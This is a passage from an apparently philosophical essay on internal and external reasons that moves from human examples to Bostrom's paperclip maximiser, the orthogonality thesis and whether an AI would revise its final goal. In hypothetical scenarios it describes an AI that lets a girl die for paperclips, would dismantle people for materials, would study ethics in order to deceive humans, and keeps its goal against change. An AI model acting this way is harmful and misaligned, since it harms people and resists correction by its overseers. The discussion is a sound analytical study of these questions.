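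At the start, Jane's curiosity gives her a reason to attend the first class, but it is unclear whether she already has a reason to attend concerts for the sake of the music. That depends on whether months of listening and thinking make up one deliberative route or several shorter ones. Williams's account leaves this open, as his remarks on vagueness would suggest. If there are several routes, Jane may acquire the reason along the way, and we need not say that she had it before she could appreciate it.

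Unlike Jane, Walter doesn't mind being indifferent to music, so on Callard's account he has no reason to enrol in the class. He could still go to the concert to see his friend and unexpectedly enjoy the music. If he was already disposed to enjoy it, Williams can say that he had a reason to listen all along, though Walter might never have discovered this by thinking.

The same could be true of the man who refuses his medicine. If he has been ill for so long that he has forgotten what being well is like, he may not know that he would enjoy it. Williams could then say that the man has a reason to take the medicine, but the man might have to take it to find out that he does.

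## Whether coherence or agency itself requires new ends

Kate wanted to settle on a career before she became devoted to surgery, and Jane was curious about music before she loved it. Walter and the man who refuses his medicine may have no such starting point. Some philosophers have therefore looked to the form of deliberation itself as a source of new ends. If sound thinking requires a person's desires to fit together, or if anyone who acts must value certain things, deliberation might produce new final ends whatever S contains.

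### From four people to everyone

Michael Smith first tried to derive new ends from coherence. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) and *Internal Reasons*, he agreed with Williams that people's reasons depend on where sound deliberation would lead them, but he required more of deliberation. According to Overton's (1996) review of *Internal Reasons*, Smith thinks a person should ask whether adding a more general desire to her specific ones would justify them and make the whole set more unified. If it would, she may properly think the enlarged set rationally preferable. Smith claims that such reasoning "creates new underived desires and destroys old".

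Suppose Helen wants her mother's hip to stop hurting, her nephew to pass his exams, a widowed customer to find some company, and her colleague to get away from a negligent landlord. She wants each of these things for its own sake, and has no desire about people in general. When a stranger with a limp moves in across the road, she notices the limp and thinks no more about it.

Helen wonders why she cares about these four people's troubles. A desire that people in general fare well would make sense of all four wishes, which otherwise seem unrelated. If she adds it, she will also want the stranger's leg to heal, because he is a person too. The new desire conflicts with her long-held wish that her sister's former husband lose his business, so a more unified set of desires would leave that wish out.

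Helen's concern for people in general does well on all three tests for a new final end. She could not infer it from her concern for four people, however many facts she added. It covers people she has never met, and it need not lapse if she falls out with her nephew. Reasoning could still have produced it, because on Smith's view her particular wishes can support the general desire without entailing it, roughly as observations can support a theory.

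Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, treats even Williams's point about imagination as a point about coherence. On this account, someone is incoherent if they would be pleased to imagine a thing for its own sake but have no disposition to bring it about. By this standard, the man who refuses his medicine is incoherent if he would enjoy vividly imagining himself well but would do nothing to become well. But the requirement applies to him only if he is already disposed to feel that pleasure.

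### Filter and generator

In *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, Hallvard Lillehammer describes sound deliberation as filtering out desires that depend on confusion, such as the desire to drink what is in the bottle of petrol. He says it also generates desires when a person needs them to make her other desires systematically justifiable, as Helen does.

Philosophers who share Williams's approach disagree about what this process includes. Gilbert Harman requires the greatest possible unity among a person's existing beliefs and desires. Williams requires relevant knowledge and imagination, but not unity. So Helen might deliberate faultlessly by Williams's standard and still not care about the stranger, while by Smith's standard she would have deliberated badly. Lillehammer argues that internalists cannot consistently say which standard is correct.

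If what counts as sound deliberation depends on Helen's own desires, a method might be sound for her because she wants to use it or because it gets her what she wants. On the first proposal, a method could be sound even if nobody could follow it. Someone might want to act only on false beliefs, for example, but doing so would require true beliefs about which beliefs were false. On the second proposal, a blunder could count as sound deliberation if it got Helen what she wanted. This proposal also leads back to the sub-Humean model that Williams set out to replace.

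If soundness instead does not depend on Helen's desires, there is a right way for her to deliberate, whatever she wants. Since deliberating is something people do, Lillehammer concludes that she has a reason to deliberate that way whatever she wants, and this would be an external reason.

That last inference is doubtful. There is a correct way to do long division, but it does not follow that anyone has a reason to do it. Lillehammer anticipates a defence that appeals to standards for belief, and replies that someone with no practical reason to respect the evidence plausibly has no theoretical reason to respect it either. But the woman who does not want to know how the film ends still seems to have a reason to believe her friend. Lillehammer has not shown that internalism refutes itself, but his argument raises a problem for Smith. If Helen must unify her desires whether or not she wants to,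 Smith has to explain why.

### Whether unity is more than tidiness

Overton asks why anyone should care about unifying and justifying all her desires. A person is not always rationally required to adopt a more unified set of desires. For example, a man who loves roses and stamps would not reason better by acquiring a general love of small colourful things. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, also argues that rational deliberation need not include making one's desires systematically justifiable.

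The purpose of unity is clearer for beliefs than for desires. A detective who finds one explanation for four odd facts has probably come closer to the truth. Smith cannot defend unity among desires in the same way, because he agrees that desires are neither true nor false. He points instead to the way people revise their fundamental moral views. Someone who condemns cruelty to dogs but not to pigs feels that she must find a relevant difference or change her mind. According to Smith, even philosophers who think that moral judgements express desires must allow for this pressure, and so must accept that it applies to some desires. He thinks Parfit's criticisms show at best that the pressure does not apply to all desires.

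This is a reasonable defence, but it limits the argument. The man with the roses and stamps is under no pressure to change. Helen is, if she thinks her mother's pain is worth ending because it is pain, since that thought already applies to the stranger's pain. If she simply finds herself wanting her mother to feel better, it is hard to see what mistake she makes by not extending that concern to the stranger.

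Smith's argument from coherence therefore applies only if S contains several desires that a more general desire could justify, and a disposition to look for such justifications and be moved by them. It does not apply to a person with a single final desire. Smith imagines a world in which everyone wants only that there be as much pleasure as possible. Their desires are already as unified as they could be, but he accepts that their wanting pleasure rather than something else would still be arbitrary.

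Even when the argument can start, it may not lead to concern for everyone. Helen is fond of all four people she wants to help. A desire for the people she is fond of to do well would unify her wishes just as well as concern for everyone would, and it would let her keep both her grudge and her indifference to the stranger. Smith says that final desires should be "suitably general", which might rule out a desire about her mother in particular. But a desire about the people one is fond of isn't about anyone in particular, so Smith would need a further argument to exclude it.

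People who start with different desires may end with different ones. Pinkerton, who enjoyed seeing the textile workers humiliated, could unify his desires around a general contempt for working-class people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Richard Joyce's objection that the desires people would reach by Smith's method depend on the desires they started with.

Smith once hoped that all ideal reasoners would reach the same desires, but he now calls this route a dead end. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's premises carefully and reject them on grounds they find satisfactory. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires, and Shcanlon with desires that fit a theory of what people owe one another. To say which began from better premises, we would already need to know what is worth wanting. We could not learn this from the search for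 unity, because its results are only as good as the beliefs and desires that go into it.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard argued in 1986 that Williams could not rule out requirements of pure reason on motivational grounds. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), she tried to derive such a requirement from something that everyone who acts for reasons must accept. Applied to Kate, her argument runs as follows.

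1. Kate can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs to take something as a reason before she can act.
2. What she takes as a reason depends on how she thinks of herself. Because she thinks of herself as a surgeon, she treats a patient's bleeding as a reason to operate.
3. She could stop thinking of herself as a surgeon, but if she had no such conception of herself, nothing would count as a reason for her.
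4. She needs such a conception because she is human, in the sense of being a reflective creature who acts for reasons. Her humanity is therefore the source of her reasons.
5. If she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
6. She must also value the humanity of other people.

This argument requires only that S take herself to have a reason to do something, no matter what. An urge she does not endorse is not enough. The man who refuses his medicine meets the condition if he thinks a crossword is worth finishing. He would then have to value his capacity to choose and act for reasons, and if his illness threatened that capacity, he would have a reason to take the medicine. He could derive this end from what he already values, but it would not be a version of wanting to finish crosswords, and it would remain after he gave them up for something else.

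Critics often reject the step from the fourth claim to the fifth, because something can be a condition of value without being valuable. Kate's work is worthwhile only because people fall ill, but she does not value illness. Korsgaard can reply that Kate's humanity is more than a condition, because it confers value on what she chooses. But collectors confer a high price on a rare stamp by wanting it, without having a price themselves.

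A better defence is that Kate already treats herself as someone who matters when she takes the fact that surgery matters to her as a good enough reason to spend her life on it. She does not infer her own value from the value of her projects. This may be true of many people, but Kate might instead think that her patients' suffering matters and that she happens to be able to relieve it. Scanlon and Parfit would say she is right. If so, her humanity would enable her to respond to reasons but would not be their source.

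Langton (2007) argues that objective and intrinsic value are less closely related than people tend to assume, and that something can be objectively valuable even though its value depends on other things. If so, we can explain how the value of Kate's work can be objective without tracing it back to something valuable in itself.

The sixth claim needs a further argument. As *Valuing humanity* points out, Korsgaard recognizes that her reasoning so far shows only that people must value their own humanity. She then uses Wittgenstein to argue that reasons are public, so if my humanity can give me a reason, it can also give you one. But the cruel husband can understand that his wife has a reason to avoid him without thinking that her reason is also his. If calling a reason public means that other people can understand it, it doesn't follow that they share it.

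Julia Markovits tries to reach a similar conclusion in *Moral Reason* (2014) by starting from internalism. Her approach is a form of constructivism. *Kantian Constructivism* (Markovits and Walden 2018) defines constructivism as the view that at least some normative facts are built from agents' attitudes and activities by a certain procedure. For Kate, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. What Kate has reason to do depends on what she already values and on procedural rationality.
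2. She takes her ends to be worth pursuing, but cannot justify them by appealing to a value they would have whatever anyone cared about.
3. Their value must therefore come from her rationally caring about them, so in valuing them she is committed to valuing herself as someone who can give ends their value.
4. Other people can do this too, so consistency requires her to value them and to take what they rationally care about as giving her reasons.

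This argument relies on consistency, whereas Korsgaard's relies on the public character of reasons. Critics can raise the same doubt about whether a source of value must itself be valuable, but they object especially to the last step. Kate could hold that what each person rationally cares about gives reasons only to that person. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in *Introduction*, describe a rational egoist who accepts that everyone has reason to promote their own interests but would prefer that others not act on those reasons. He is consistent because he applies the same principle to everyone.

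Markovits's argument therefore has to start from a person who not only cares about his end but also thinks it matters in a way that gives other people reason to care about it. Many people do think this about their ends, and the argument should carry some weight with them, but an egoist can reply that he never thought this about his own.

Another objection is that these arguments would provide the wrong kind of reason. Stuart (2022), in *Externalism or Bust*, argues that moral reasons must have real weight, apply to people whatever they want, and have the right grounding. Korsgaard's and Markovits's arguments would give the cruel husband a reason to stop because he would otherwise fail to value something he is committed to valuing. But his wife's fear seems to be a reason for him to stop whether or not his attitudes commit him to anything.

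### An aim that every action has

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, looks for something all agents share that is not one of their ends. He points out that nobody could play a game whose object was just "winning", because players must know what counts as winning. Similarly, people cannot reason about what to do if their only instruction is to find the rational thing to do. An externalist can add morality or welfare to the instruction to make it more definite, but must then justify the addition to people who care about neither.

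Velleman's alternative is based on belief. Believing a claim, unlike only imagining it, involves trying to get the truth right. Evidence is therefore a reason for belief for anyone in a position to form beliefs on the subject. A person with no inclination towards the truth about it would not be forming beliefs about it at all, so he would not be an irrational believer.

Similarly, a chess player has reason to sacrifice a pawn only in relation to the aim of winning, but everyone playing chess has this aim. Even an adult who hopes to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old must still pursue it, however ineffectually, because if he moves the pieces aimlessly, he is no longer playing.

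Velleman looks for a similar aim in action by comparing two catches. In the first, a child knocks a glass off a table and your hand shoots out before you realize what is happening. In the second, an older child tells you to catch a glass and throws it to you, and you catch it intentionally. Both movements are directed at saving the glass, but only the second is under your conscious control. In the second case, you accept that you are going to reach out, and you reach out partly because you accept this. Velleman thinks that every full-blooded action involves an inclination towards this kind of control, which he calls autonomy.

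On this view, your recognition that you want to save the glass is a reason to reach for it because it helps you know what you would be doing. Velleman concludes that reasons depend on an inclination, but one that people must have to be agents, so reasons are neither internal nor external in the usual sense.

So S need not contain anything that distinguishes one agent from another. But the shared aim has very little content. Velleman insists that it is not an end, since only someone who is already an agent can have ends. The man who refuses his medicine may know exactly what he is doing and why, and if so, he is already in conscious control. Velleman suggests that considerations unconnected with a person's desires might also engage this aim, but he does not identify any that would lead the man to care about his health.

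### What an ideal agent would want

Smith's later theory derives more definite desires from the nature of agency. *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith, 2013) begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's observation that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar does not get caught, but no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. Smith thinks agents have such a standard too. Since agents act on their beliefs to satisfy their desires, an ideal agent is fully able to know the world and get what he wants in it. Smith argues that every ideal agent would also have certain desires.

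1. The two abilities can conflict. A father may want to believe that his daughter is happy, whether or not she is. To satisfy this desire he must be prepared to ignore the evidence, but to know the world he must respect it.
2. An ideal agent's mind is as coherent as possible, so he has an overriding desire not to interfere with his own knowledge.
3. Being ideal now includes doing what one can to be ideal later. He therefore wants to keep his abilities and not to interfere with his future use of them.
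4. He cannot directly control his future beliefs and desires, just as he cannot directly control other people's. It would be arbitrary to protect only his own future abilities.
5. He therefore wants everyone whose abilities depend on what he does to have them, and he wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

Smith calls these the desires to help and not to interfere. He holds that people have reason to want what ideal versions of themselves would want, so he concludes that everyone has reason to help and not interfere. The cruel husband would have a reason to stop terrifying his wife, and the man with the medicine would have a reason to protect his own future abilities.

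The fourth step is hard to defend. A man may have only indirect control over his future self, but that self will remember his marriage and continue his projects. By keeping himself able to act next year, he makes it more likely that he will achieve what he wants now, whereas helping a stranger may achieve nothing he wants. An egoist could therefore accept the first three steps and give a reason for stopping there.

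In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith puts more emphasis on reliability. He thinks ideal agents would reliably do what they have most reason to do across a wide range of circumstances. If they could desire anything at all, their success would be fragile, because their own later desires or other people's actions might get in the way. It would be more secure if they all wanted to help and not interfere. Smith therefore says that people who lack these desires are open to rational criticism, and that ideal agents live among other ideal agents.

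Smith's argument supports a person's concern for his own future better than his concern for other people. A man who does not care whether he interferes with his future self puts his own later success at risk. But his protection from his neighbours comes from their desire not to interfere with him, rather than from his desire not to interfere with them. Smith's stipulation that ideal agents live together does not explain why a man with considerate neighbours must be considerate himself.

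Smith admits that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons vague, and thinks people will have to settle them partly by agreeing on social rules. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) defends two moral principles that must be weighed against each other. One resembles a deontological principle, which limits how people may treat one another, and the other resembles a consequentialist principle, which requires them to bring about good results.

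On Smith's later view, people can have these reasons even if S contains no concern for anyone, as long as they are agents who can understand reasons. But to reach the new desires by deliberating, a person must also be disposed to want what he believes an ideal version of himself would want. Smith thinks coherence requires this disposition. A husband who lacked it could accept the whole argument and still not want to treat his wife any better.

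### Why be an agent?

In *Constitutivism*, Enoch grants that deriving reasons from the nature of action is attractive because it promises to explain their authority without mysterious facts or ways of knowing them. But he objects that people can ask why they should be agents of the kind the theory describes. A "shmagent" is very like an agent but lacks the aim or desire that the theory says agents must have. If we tell him that he is not really an agent, he can say that he doesn't mind and ask what reason he has to become one. Smith's example of the burglar raises a similar worry. A good burglar does not get caught, but a burglar may have no reason to be good at burglary.

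The best answer is that someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do. If deliberation has a constitutive aim, he must have that aim to ask the question seriously. A chess player can leave the board and consider whether to play again, but considering whether to be an agent already requires being one. Velleman can also accept that there may be no reason to be an agent. Reasons for action would not apply to a creature without the aim, just as reasons for sacrificing a pawn do not apply to someone who isn't playing chess.

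Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every evening may see no point in trying to win. But the prisoner can judge the game by his other aims, while people can judge agency only by deliberating. This seems enough to defend Velleman, because even a person who decides to live on impulse has to make that decision.

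It does not defend Smith's theory as well. Only ideal agents must have the desires to help and not interfere, and the cruel husband can deliberate without them. He can ask why he should become more like an ideal agent without imagining giving up agency. Korsgaard is in a better position, since the husband takes himself to have reasons and so cannot reject her starting point. But he can still ask why this commits him to valuing his own humanity, and why valuing his own would commit him to valuing his wife's.

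## Whether a reasoner that values only paperclips has missed a reason

Everyone in the examples so far cares about several things at once. Even the cruel husband presumably wants a quiet house and the good opinion of his neighbours. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says it is easy to conceive of an artificial intelligence whose one fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, keep calculating digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as it can. The paperclip case became the stock example, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a paper Bostrom wrote in 2003.

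Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use the paperclip example to discuss danger, since a powerful machine that valued only paperclips might take people apart for materials. The example is also a purer version of the case of the man who refuses his medicine, because we can stipulate that an imaginary machine is as indifferent as that man, but we could seldom be sure that a real person was.

### Clippy and Magpie

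In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the paperclip-maker Clippy. To test Williams's view, we need an exact description of Clippy. It has no false beliefs, overlooks no fact relevant to its choices, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Its S contains one final end, that there be as many paperclips as possible. A paperclip is a piece of bent steel wire that can hold ten sheets of paper together, and each one counts once, whenever and wherever it exists. When an action's outcome depends on chance, Clippy goes by the expected number of paperclips. For example, it prefers an even chance of 100 paperclips or none, which counts as 50, to a certain 40.

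Clippy has many instrumental ends, such as getting steel and keeping its machines running. But its S contains none of the other things Williams allowed in an S. Nothing bores or delights it, and it has no loyalties. It also isn't disposed to look for a justification of its final end, or to do whatever it believes there is reason to do.

A second reasoner, Magpie, is just as well informed and careful. It too will not accept fewer paperclips for the sake of anything else. But Magpie is also curious about how things work, for no further purpose, and it cares a little about what matters to people. These concerns affect its choices only between actions that it expects to produce the same number of paperclips. Someone who watched the two machines for a year might not be able to tell them apart.

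### Where each could start deliberating

Miriam could work out what a good daughter does because her end was vague and she had other ends for it to fit. Clippy's only end is precise. Suppose we loosened the definition of a paperclip, so that Clippy had to decide whether plastic clips count. Richardson's method is to choose the version that best fits one's other ends, but Clippy has none, and whichever version it chose would still be a version of making paperclips. Magpie has more to deliberate about, since caring about what matters to other people is about as vague as an end can be. If the people living beside its factory complain about the noise, Magpie has to consider whether caring about them means doing what they ask.

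Schmidtz's route seems closed to Clippy as well. Clippy doesn't want something to live for and never wonders whether paperclips are worth making, so it is closer to *Homo economicus* than to Kate. Bostrom points out, though, that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, because others will deal with it only if they can see that it has that goal. A mine owner, for example, might refuse to sell Clippy iron otherwise. If Clippy then gave itself that goal, it would have deliberated from paperclips alone to a new final end, which could outlast its business with the mine. So an agent with a single end can gain others, but Clippy can choose only those it expects to lead to more paperclips. Magpie is less restricted, and might settle on metallurgy just to have something to study, much as Kate settled on surgery.

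Imagination does little to change Clippy's ends. Clippy may predict exactly when a widow will cry at a funeral, but picturing her grief does not move it, because nothing in its S responds to the thought. Perhaps enough picturing could give a machine a new disposition, as a winter of reading novels did for Walter. But if Clippy's reasoning did not call for the change, it would be more like the change in the man's tastes after a blow to the head.

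Magpie might examine the crystals in a batch of steel to make stronger wire, find them absorbing, and start examining crystals that are no use for wire. Clippy would examine the steel too. Yudkowsky observes that such a reasoner needs no curiosity to do science, provided it understands why research will be useful later. But Clippy's interest in crystals fails the dependence test, because it would end as soon as Clippy stopped expecting the research to lead to more paperclips.

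A mind with only one final desire has no others to unify it with, so Smith's search for unity does not apply to it. Markovits also thinks that sound reasoning favours a systematic set of ends. But she concedes, in a passage Sobel (2016) quotes in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, that the commitments of someone who cares only about stamp collecting would look quite systematic. She objects instead that he lacks humility, because he dismisses what most other people find valuable and cannot defend doing so.

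Sobel thinks this objection works against a collector who holds that his own rational concerns create value for everyone and other people's create none, but not against one who, like the rational egoist, thinks each person's concerns give reasons only to that person. Clippy need not make even the egoist's claim, and if it doesn't claim that paperclips are valuable, the charge of arrogance hardly applies to it.

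The arguments from agency may not apply to Clippy, because Korsgaard starts from someone who takes something to be a reason, and Markovits from someone who takes her ends to matter. A review of Markovits's *Moral Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her argument as addressed to anyone who has any ends at all, and then, as if this were the same group, to anyone who thinks that anything matters. Clippy may have ends without thinking that anything matters. Yudkowsky suggests thinking of it as a machine that considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. It acts on the answers without ever judging that paperclips are good or that its plan is justified.

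If Clippy pursues paperclips without thinking they are worth making, Korsgaard and Markovits have no premise it accepts from which to argue. If it does think they are worth making, their arguments can begin, but Clippy could reply, as an egoist would, that its ends are reasons only for itself. Clippy could completely achieve Velleman's aim of conscious control, because that aim requires so little. Smith's ideal agents want to preserve their own future abilities, and Clippy already wants to preserve its own as a means to making paperclips.

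So Magpie might arrive at ends that Clippy cannot reach, although Magpie is no more intelligent or better informed. Clippy seems immovable largely because its S contains so little. A mind with a single exact end lacks nearly everything that reasoning about ends could use, so the example does not show that such reasoning is powerless in general. People are much more like Magpie than Clippy, though no single concern dominates their others so completely.

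### Three ways to miss a reason

Suppose Clippy is about to take down a footbridge for its four tonnes of steel, enough for about four million paperclips at a gram each. A girl is halfway across and will be safe if Clippy waits two minutes, but waiting would leave Clippy's machines idle and result in 6,000 fewer paperclips. Nobody will ever find out what happened, and the girl's survival would make no other difference to the number of paperclips, so Clippy does not wait.

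Clippy might have missed a reason by failing to draw an inference. Perhaps it knew the price of scrap and the cost of dismantling bridges, but never worked out that scrap was the cheaper source of steel. Or it might have missed a reason by not knowing a fact, as the hotel guest in Parfit's story failed to notice that the canal was frozen. If the bridge were aluminium under its grey paint, Clippy would have had a reason to leave it alone, even if it didn't know that. Williams would accept that Clippy missed a reason in both cases, because both reasons come from its interest in paperclips. But by stipulation, Clippy makes neither mistake.

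The other possibility is that Clippy failed to respond to something that counts in favour of waiting. It knows that the girl is there, how far she will fall and what the fall will do to her. If her life counts in favour of waiting regardless of what Clippy wants, then Clippy has missed a reason in this sense, and neither more information nor better logic would have helped.

When people say that a machine which values only paperclips must be missing something, they usually mean that it fails to respond to a reason. This is easily confused with a gap in its knowledge, which a cleverer machine would fill. It takes a separate argument to show that a cleverer machine would also respond to the reason.

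### Five verdicts on the footbridge

Philosophers who disagree about the cruel husband should disagree about Clippy too. The middle column of the table gives each philosopher's general view. The last column applies that view to Clippy and does not report anything the philosopher said about paperclips.

| Philosopher | Own stated view | Application to Clippy |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | There is a reason only if a sound deliberative route leads to the act from the agent's S | No reason to wait, so none missed |
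| McDowell | Ethical reasons can apply to people they leave cold, who may need a conversion to see them | Probably a reason missed, if upbringing could ever have taught Clippy to see it |
| Scanlon | Someone can be mistaken about reasons without being irrational | A reason missed, but no irrationality |
| Parfit | All reasons are external | A reason missed |
| Markovits | Reasons depend on existing ends, but anyone who thinks something matters must value humanity | A reason missed if Clippy thinks paperclips matter, otherwise none |

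Williams asks at the end of *Internal and external reasons* whether we can define a notion of rationality on which the rational action for someone is in no way relative to his existing motivations, and he answers no. He would therefore call it bluff to accuse Clippy of irrationality, though he could add that the girl's father has every reason to switch the machine off.

Williams's view has an odd result for Magpie. Magpie cares a little about what matters to other people, and the girl's life matters to her, so Magpie could reason soundly from its S to some motivation to wait. If Williams's condition is sufficient as well as necessary, Magpie therefore has a reason to wait, though 6,000 paperclips outweigh it. Magpie takes down the bridge as promptly as Clippy does, yet on this reading of Williams, Magpie acted against a reason and Clippy had no reason to wait. According to Parfit, both had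 the same reason to wait.

The "probably" and "if" in the table reflect a doubt that the husband's case did not raise. A falling rock that killed the girl would not have missed a reason. Unlike a rock, Clippy can plan. But if it considers only factual questions, it never judges that the girl's life gives it no reason to wait, so it is hard to say that it is mistaken about reasons, as Scanlon would say of the husband. Externalists have to say whether being able to plan is enough for an agent to have reasons, or whether the agent must also be able to think about what counts in favour of what. If it must, Clippy may have missed no reason, though on quite different grounds from Williams's. A version of Clippy that could think about reasons and still cared only about paperclips would be in the husband's position.

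Markovits faces a related difficulty. Her argument presumes that everyone's ends matter equally, which Clippy does not presume and a moral sceptic can refuse to. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, if the sceptic refuses, Markovits's own internalism seems to commit her to withdrawing the claim that the sceptic has moral reasons.

Telling Clippy that it had a reason to wait would be useless, but this does not count against the externalist verdict that it had one. Williams asked what leverage external reasons would give morality over a fanatical Nazi. Parfit, in *Normativity*, replies that when we believe other people have reasons, our aim is "not influence, but truth". The Nazis acted wrongly even if the wrongness of their acts did not move them.

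### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom holds that something could be both superbly intelligent and devoted to paperclips, and this could be true even if Parfit is right that Clippy missed a reason. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding.

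Bostrom illustrates the difference with a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the suffering as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man could, for example, be very good at arranging for painful appointments to fall on Tuesdays.

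An externalist can likewise say that Clippy is substantively at fault, because it does not respond to the girl's life, even though its procedural rationality is perfect. Bostrom's thesis concerns only procedural rationality. He allows that there may even be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. His thesis could still be true if a mind could plan perfectly while lacking some faculty needed to understand those facts.

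He also denies that the thesis depends on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate, though he thinks Hume's view would support it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a mind might be very intelligent without acquiring them. Someone might also be able to build a powerful planner so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs and desires.

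The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis is literally false, and restricts it to goals that are simple enough to be workable and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Making paperclips meets both conditions. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it may be hard in practice to give a machine any particular goal.

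To refute the thesis, then, an opponent needs much more than external reasons. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) lists three conditions that must hold for moral truth to make a superintelligent machine behave well. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. The paper calls this combination a tall order. The third condition is a very strong claim related to moral judgement internalism, but has no connection to Williams's reasons internalism. Parfit's view supports at most the first condition.

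Externalists should find Clippy quite easy to accept, since they already believe that a reason can apply to someone whom no amount of deliberation would move. Clippy is harder for Smith and Korsgaard, who think that being fully rational brings certain concerns with it. They could still keep their views by saying that Clippy, though skilled, is less than fully rational.

### Whether intelligence includes seeing what is worthwhile

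Many people still doubt that a mind far cleverer than ours would go on making paperclips. Armstrong says people argue surprisingly often that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He cites A. Kornai, who starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

A simpler argument does not depend on any particular moral theory. We expect a very intelligent machine to discover truths of mathematics and physics that we have missed. If there are also truths about what is worth pursuing, it would be strange if the machine missed them, especially since it would have to study human ethics closely to predict or deceive us. Once it saw that suffering matters and paperclips do not, it would change its goals.

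The comparison with mathematics is less helpful than it looks. If Clippy gets its sums wrong, its furnaces fail and it makes fewer paperclips, so whatever improves Clippy as a paperclip-maker will tend to correct its arithmetic. But a false belief about whether paperclips are worth making doesn't reduce the number it makes. Clippy will learn what people think about ethics because this helps it predict them, but that is knowledge about people. A defender of the argument can reply that reasoning is a general ability, and that a mind able to follow the most abstract mathematics would go on to reason about ethics too, which may well be true of some minds.

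Even if Clippy comes to believe that the girl's life counts in favour of waiting, the belief may not move it. Parfit holds that our beliefs about reasons would always move us if we were fully rational in practical matters, so he could say that an unmoved Clippy is not fully rational. But Clippy would still be just as good at planning. It would simply have one more true belief that made no difference to the number of paperclips. The same belief might have more effect on Magpie, whose S contains something the belief can connect with.

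An opponent might answer that such a machine would not be truly intelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden.

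This describes swallows well, which learn about insects and weather because they have chicks to feed. Bostrom would agree about anything that evolved. He says it would be no great surprise if even an alien cared about food, injury and its offspring. But showing that a mind's values guide what it learns does not show which values it must have. Clippy learns about steel because it values paperclips, just as swallows learn about insects because they have chicks to feed. The objection gives us some reason to doubt that a mind like Clippy would ever evolve, but much less reason to doubt that one is possible.

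Yudkowsky points out that reserving the word "intelligent" for minds with worthwhile ends would not change what a paperclip-maker could do. A machine that could surround a star with collectors and use all its energy would be just as powerful whatever we called it.

A stronger objection is that a worthless goal would make a mind think less well. Perhaps Clippy could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless it was, and a mind that missed this would also reason worse about other subjects. Yudkowsky accepts that this, if true, would refute what he calls the strong form of the thesis, the claim that a mind devoted to paperclips need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient in any special way. The weak form is only the claim that a mind that pursues paperclips is possible.

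To support the thesis, Armstrong imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty thinking of ways to make more, and we would remember to harvest food and eat meanwhile. So planning for paperclips is no harder than other planning, and a machine could do it without the aliens' money, simply because paperclips were its goal. Armstrong adds that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that a society would fail to design an efficient machine with the goal in question, even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed.

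Neither argument quite answers the worry. People working for the aliens would keep all their other ends and know what the money was for, so they would not need a blind spot. And an opponent could accept that Armstrong's society would fail, just as a society would fail if it spent a million years trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

Still, Clippy does not seem to need the blind spot. It can consider the claim that paperclips are pointless as calmly as any other, work out who believes it and why, and perhaps conclude that it is true. Clippy would have to avoid the thought only if the thought might motivate it, and nothing in its S makes that possible. A man who had spent his life making paperclips might well have to avoid the thought, because he would also want his life to have amounted to something.

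## Whether such a reasoner would change its goal by reflecting

Whether a machine has a reason to give up making paperclips is a separate question from whether it would ever do so. Many writers on artificial intelligence predict that its goal would hardly ever change, however intelligent it became. They mostly rely on one argument, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sets out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

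### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose something prompts Clippy, the reasoner that values only paperclips, to consider preserving ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a criterion. It has not changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips. It will therefore adopt a goal G only if

E(N | adopt G) > E(N | keep the present goal),

where N is the number of paperclips there will ever be and E is the expected value. The merits of G appear nowhere in this formula, except so far as pursuing G would affect N. A machine that looked after forests would make few paperclips, so Clippy keeps its goal.

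Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, compares such a reasoner to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has reason not to want this desire to change, because he might then join the other side. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, states and then rejects another version of the argument, in which only a higher goal could justify changing a final goal, and by definition there is no higher goal.

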